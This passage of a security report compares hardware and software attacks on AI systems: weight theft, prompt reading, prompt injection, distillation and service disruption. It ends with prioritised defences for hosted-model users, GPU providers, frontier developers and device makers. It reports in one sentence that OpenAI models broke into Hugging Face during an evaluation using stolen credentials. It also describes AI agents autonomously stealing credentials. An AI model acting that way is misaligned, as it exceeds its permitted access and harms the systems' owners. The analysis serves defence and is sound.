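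On 24 October, an intruder also reached Fireworks' development machines through the outside cloud provider that hosted them. Fireworks has not said publicly how much of any model the attackers obtained or whether what they obtained would work. According to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), Fireworks said in its first notice that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. The company took about a month to correct this, even though it had outside investigators.

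According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, the attackers also took transcripts of users' chats with the AI in Notion, a workplace app that used Fireworks. The leak affected less than 1% of workspaces, and most records did not name their authors. But the transcripts contained everything the users had typed, including any passwords they had pasted in. By contrast, the cache attacks on local models recover one user's text at a time, with errors.

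The same breach let the attacker distribute malicious software through Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes how a key that Cursor had given Fireworks opened a store of coding-session records. Some of these records contained other credentials, which the attacker used to enter more of Cursor's systems. On 29 October, the attacker put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. It tried to install a backdoor on their computers, so the attacker didn't need to alter a model's weights.

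Criminals have stolen finished models too. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a Japanese summary of a Google report, describes attackers who broke into a healthcare organisation, stole proprietary AI models and pharmaceutical research, then demanded a ransom. Google also saw more attempts to steal companies' own models and AI research in the second quarter of 2026. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked without a break-in in 2023. Meta shared them with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

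Some attackers want a model's abilities and don't need its weights. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a report that members of an online forum had used Claude Mythos Preview before its general release. One of them had access through a job at an Anthropic contractor.

Others use distillation, which trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. ITmedia describes a campaign against Google's models that used more than 100 million prompts, spread over thousands of credentials and fraudulent accounts. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six companies in China of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. In February, Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) had described frequent extraction attempts by private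 companies, but no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed groups. A distilled model only approximates the original, but that may be enough for a competitor who wants a capable model cheaply.

### Four goals and the best route to each

The table compares one of the strongest published hardware routes to each goal with a strong software route. Costs are for an attacker using a method that someone else has already developed.

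| Goal | Route | Access needed | Cost | Reliability | Yield | Traces | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal weights | Hardware: Rowhammer on GPU page tables | Code on the victim's GPU | Minutes to a day of GPU time | Affected cards only; much harder with ECC on | About 16 GB in 90 seconds | Few; with ECC off, the GPU records no flips | ECC helps, but weak cells remain |
| Steal weights | Software: stolen storage credentials | A valid key, from anywhere | Low | High until the owner revokes the key | Whole files at network speed | Access logs | Revoke the key |
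| Read prompts | Hardware: timing the CPU cache | A program on the same computer | Low, after training a model to correct readings | Good for short chats, poor for the wording of long prompts | One user's text, with errors | Almost none | Load a private copy of the model file |
| Read prompts | Software: stolen credentials at a supplier | A valid key, from anywhere | Low | High if the supplier stores chats | Exact text from many users | Access logs | Revoke the key; store fewer chats |
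| Change behaviour | Hardware: flipping bits in weights | Code on the victim's GPU | Minutes to hours of GPU time | Easy to ruin a model, hard to steer one | Usually useless answers | Wrong outputs that look like a faulty chip | Reload the weights; turn on ECC |
| Change behaviour | Software: prompt injection | Text that the model will read | An email | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts in one contest | An action the attacker chose | The text itself, if someone finds it | Limit permissions; no complete fix |
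| Stop the service | Hardware: repeated memory errors | Code on the victim's GPU | About an hour of hammering per crash | Shown on one card with ECC on | One GPU at a time | Logged crashes that resemble a defect | Remove the tenant; perhaps replace the card |
| Stop the service | Software: stolen administrator account | A valid login, from anywhere | Low | High until the owner revokes it | Every server the account controls | Access logs | Revoke the login and restart |

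Most of the difference in cost comes from the differences in the access column. Three of the four hardware routes require running code on the victim's GPU, and the fourth requires running it on the same computer. An attacker can use a key from anywhere but must first obtain it, which a well-run company may make difficult.

The Rowhammer route to model weights applies to workstation cards, but frontier models sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where no program has yet produced a bit flip. The most credible hardware routes to those models' weights are intercepting data on the server's buses and using a forged attestation to obtain the decryption key. TEE.fail showed that someone who controls a host can forge the attestation cheaply.

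Thieves have to move the weights out of the building whether they use a hardware or software attack. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 140 GB takes about 19 minutes. A defender can limit how much data leaves, but Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights can be compressed heavily enough to make theft easier. Compression would help a thief who had stolen a password as much as one who had read GPU memory.

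An attacker who only wants to interrupt another tenant may not need the hammering listed in the last hardware row. When programs share a GPU through MPS, a fatal fault in one stops all the others, so the attacker should only need to crash their own program. An attacker with a stolen account can also deprive its owner of service by using up the quota. Greig cites cases from Google's incident responders in which thieves ran language models on other organisations' accounts, with charges above $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total.

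The clearest advantage of hardware attacks over software attacks is that they leave fewer traces. Reading a cache or leftover memory normally creates no log entry, whereas a storage service can record every download. This may matter to an intelligence agency that wants to read one target's prompts for months, but it matters less to a criminal who must reveal the theft to demand a ransom.

### Whether anyone has used a hardware flaw in a real attack

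Sims writes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody has reported a Rowhammer attack in the wild. In 2025, Intel knew of no real attacks using flaws like Branch Privilege Injection, and The Hacker News reported none using TEE.fail. Researchers ran L1TF Reloaded outside the laboratory, but only against their own machines.

Outside machine learning, people have exploited physical weaknesses in chips for years. For example, owners of the Xbox 360 games console disturbed its processor's reset signal to run unauthorised software. They had the console at home and could try as often as they liked, as could someone who buys a camera containing a valuable machine learning model.

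The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that none has happened if a real attack would be likely to come to light. If that probability is d, the lack of reports multiplies the odds that an attack has happened by 1 − d. This cuts the odds to a tenth for an attack that victims would report 90% of the time, but hardly changes them for one that would come to light 5% of the time.

Rowhammer attacks on GPUs with ECC enabled are fairly conspicuous because they cause repeated crashes, although operators may blame the hardware. The lack of reported attacks is therefore some evidence that they aren't happening. It is very little evidence for cache timing attacks or LeftoverLocals, because victims would have nothing to report. This doesn't make secret use likely, but defenders have to judge the risk from the access and skill an attack requires, because the incident record can't show whether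 these attacks are being used.

The lack of publicly reported attacks is also stronger evidence that criminals aren't exploiting these vulnerabilities than that states aren't. Criminals who steal data for money usually have to sell it or threaten the victim, which gives investigators something to find. Experts RAND interviewed said that the best-resourced states' operations rarely become public.

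There is similarly little evidence that attackers have exploited the GPU software flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no exploitation of NVIDIAScape. But CISA made the entry on 18 July 2025, one day after Wiz published its account, so it is of little use for judging what happened later. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* found no reports that anyone had exploited the newer toolkit flaw by 13 November 2026, but warns that a lack of evidence does not show that systems are safe. The case for fixing these bugs before worrying about Rowhammer therefore rests on how easy they are to exploit.

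Attackers have also exploited a flaw in Ray, a framework for spreading AI work over many machines, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*. The evidence is strongest for stolen credentials, which have led to confirmed losses of prompts, datasets and at least parts of models.

### Whether AI is narrowing the cost gap

AI is making some attacks easier, and the documented examples from 2026 involve software. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw with no available fix) that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented this.

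In September, SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) described a system of AI agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker built it from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions, and it handled technical problems without an operator. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation, using stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. However, Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* reports that humans remain involved in attacks and that many of the AI techniques are still experimental.

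So far, AI has made the software routes easier, and they were already the easier ones. It could plausibly do the same for parts of a hardware attack. Much of the work behind GPUBreach consisted of studying NVIDIA's driver and writing programs to control where it placed page tables, and a capable coding model might speed up both. Other parts would be harder to accelerate. The search for bit flips that could defeat ECC took about four days on a real card, and a model cannot attach a probe to a server without physical access. Studying a chip also requires access to the chip, whereas an agent looking for software bugs can test thousands of ideas on copies of a program.

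The gap may therefore widen before it narrows, but defenders' use of AI could matter more in the longer run. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 40 large technology companies so they could fix vulnerabilities before attackers found them. If such work removes many software bugs while vulnerable chips stay in service for years, hardware flaws will make up a larger share of the remaining vulnerabilities.

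### A company using a hosted model

This company sends prompts to someone else's servers and has no control over the processors. Its priorities, in order, are:

1. Protect the keys and data it gives to suppliers. Notion and Cursor lost data through Fireworks, and the remedies are cheap. The company can restrict what each key opens, replace keys regularly and delete data the supplier no longer needs.
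2. Limit what a successful prompt injection can do. This becomes the first priority if the model reads outside email or web pages and can also send messages or run commands, because any stranger can then reach it.
3. Set spending limits and alerts on its AI accounts. A thief who resells access can run up a very large bill before anyone notices.
4. Ask how the provider separates its customers. For the most sensitive prompts, the company might pay for a dedicated server or confidential computing. Jain and colleagues put the extra delay from confidential computing at roughly 10% to 20% and say that most models run without it.

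Hardware comes last because the company can do little about it beyond choosing a provider. A lawyer or doctor whose prompts would interest a government has more reason to move the fourth item up.

### A provider renting out shared GPUs

The provider invites strangers to run code on its machines, so it faces hardware attacks that its customers' other suppliers may never encounter.

1. Secure staff accounts and the provider's own suppliers. One internal credential can open many customers' accounts without the attacker ever sharing a machine with them. Fireworks had two incidents in a month, one involving its own credentials and one that came through another company.
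2. Put each customer's containers inside a virtual machine and install NVIDIA's updates quickly. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier such as virtualisation, because a container escape exposes everyone on the host. The Virtual GPU Manager flaws show why the updates are still necessary.
3. Turn on ECC and the IOMMU, and avoid dividing affected GDDR6 cards between customers who do not trust each other. The slowdown from ECC is a modest price for a service that sells isolation.
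4. Record GPU memory errors by customer as well as by card. An operator who sees only the card may replace it and put the same attacker on another one.

A provider that rents slices of these cards with ECC off should deal with the third item immediately. Doing so takes only a settings change, and the attack code for GPUBreach is public. Universities with shared GPU servers are in much the same position.

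### A developer guarding frontier weights

A frontier developer has to consider states as well as criminals, and its most valuable asset is one set of files.

1. Reduce the number of people and programs that can read the weights. Someone with legitimate access, or that person's credentials, can copy the whole model at once. This matches RAND's advice to put the basic controls first.
2. Limit how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. If a thief can send out only 1 GB a day unnoticed, a 140 GB model takes 140 days, or 35 days if compressed to a quarter of its size. This works against hardware and software thefts alike, including ones that exploit a flaw nobody has discovered yet.
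3. Watch for distillation. Perfect protection for the weights does not stop a competitor from collecting answers through thousands of false accounts.
4. Protect the buses, the links between GPUs and the machines that produce attestations. These measures matter mainly against attackers who can enter the data centre or compel its operator.

The items are ranked by the losses most likely today, not by when work on them should begin. New chip protections take years, so a developer that expects to face a state's best operations has to start on the fourth item now. For that developer, the fourth item may deserve as much money as the first, because even if every account is well defended, a state may still be able to get into the building.

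### A model on a phone or workstation

If the owner wants to keep conversations private, ordinary software is again the main concern:

1. Install programs only from trusted sources. On a workstation, a malicious program can often simply read saved chats from the disk. Phones usually keep apps' files apart, so leaks like LeftoverLocals add more there, though only under specific conditions.
2. Install driver and system updates. CVE-2026-24187, for instance, affected ordinary gaming cards.
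3. On a workstation that several people use, give each user a separate account, load a private copy of the model file, and turn on the IOMMU and, where the card supports it, ECC.

A company that sells a device with its own model inside has a different problem, because the buyer may be the attacker and can open the case:

1. Keep the most valuable model on a server if the product can work that way. The buyer cannot extract weights that were never on the device.
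2. Encrypt the model file and tie the key to the device. Otherwise, the buyer may be able to copy the file from storage without attacking the chip at all.
3. Add protection against probes, such as shielding or masking. BarraCUDA showed that this threat is real, but the protection is worth its cost only if someone would spend days on measurements to steal the model.
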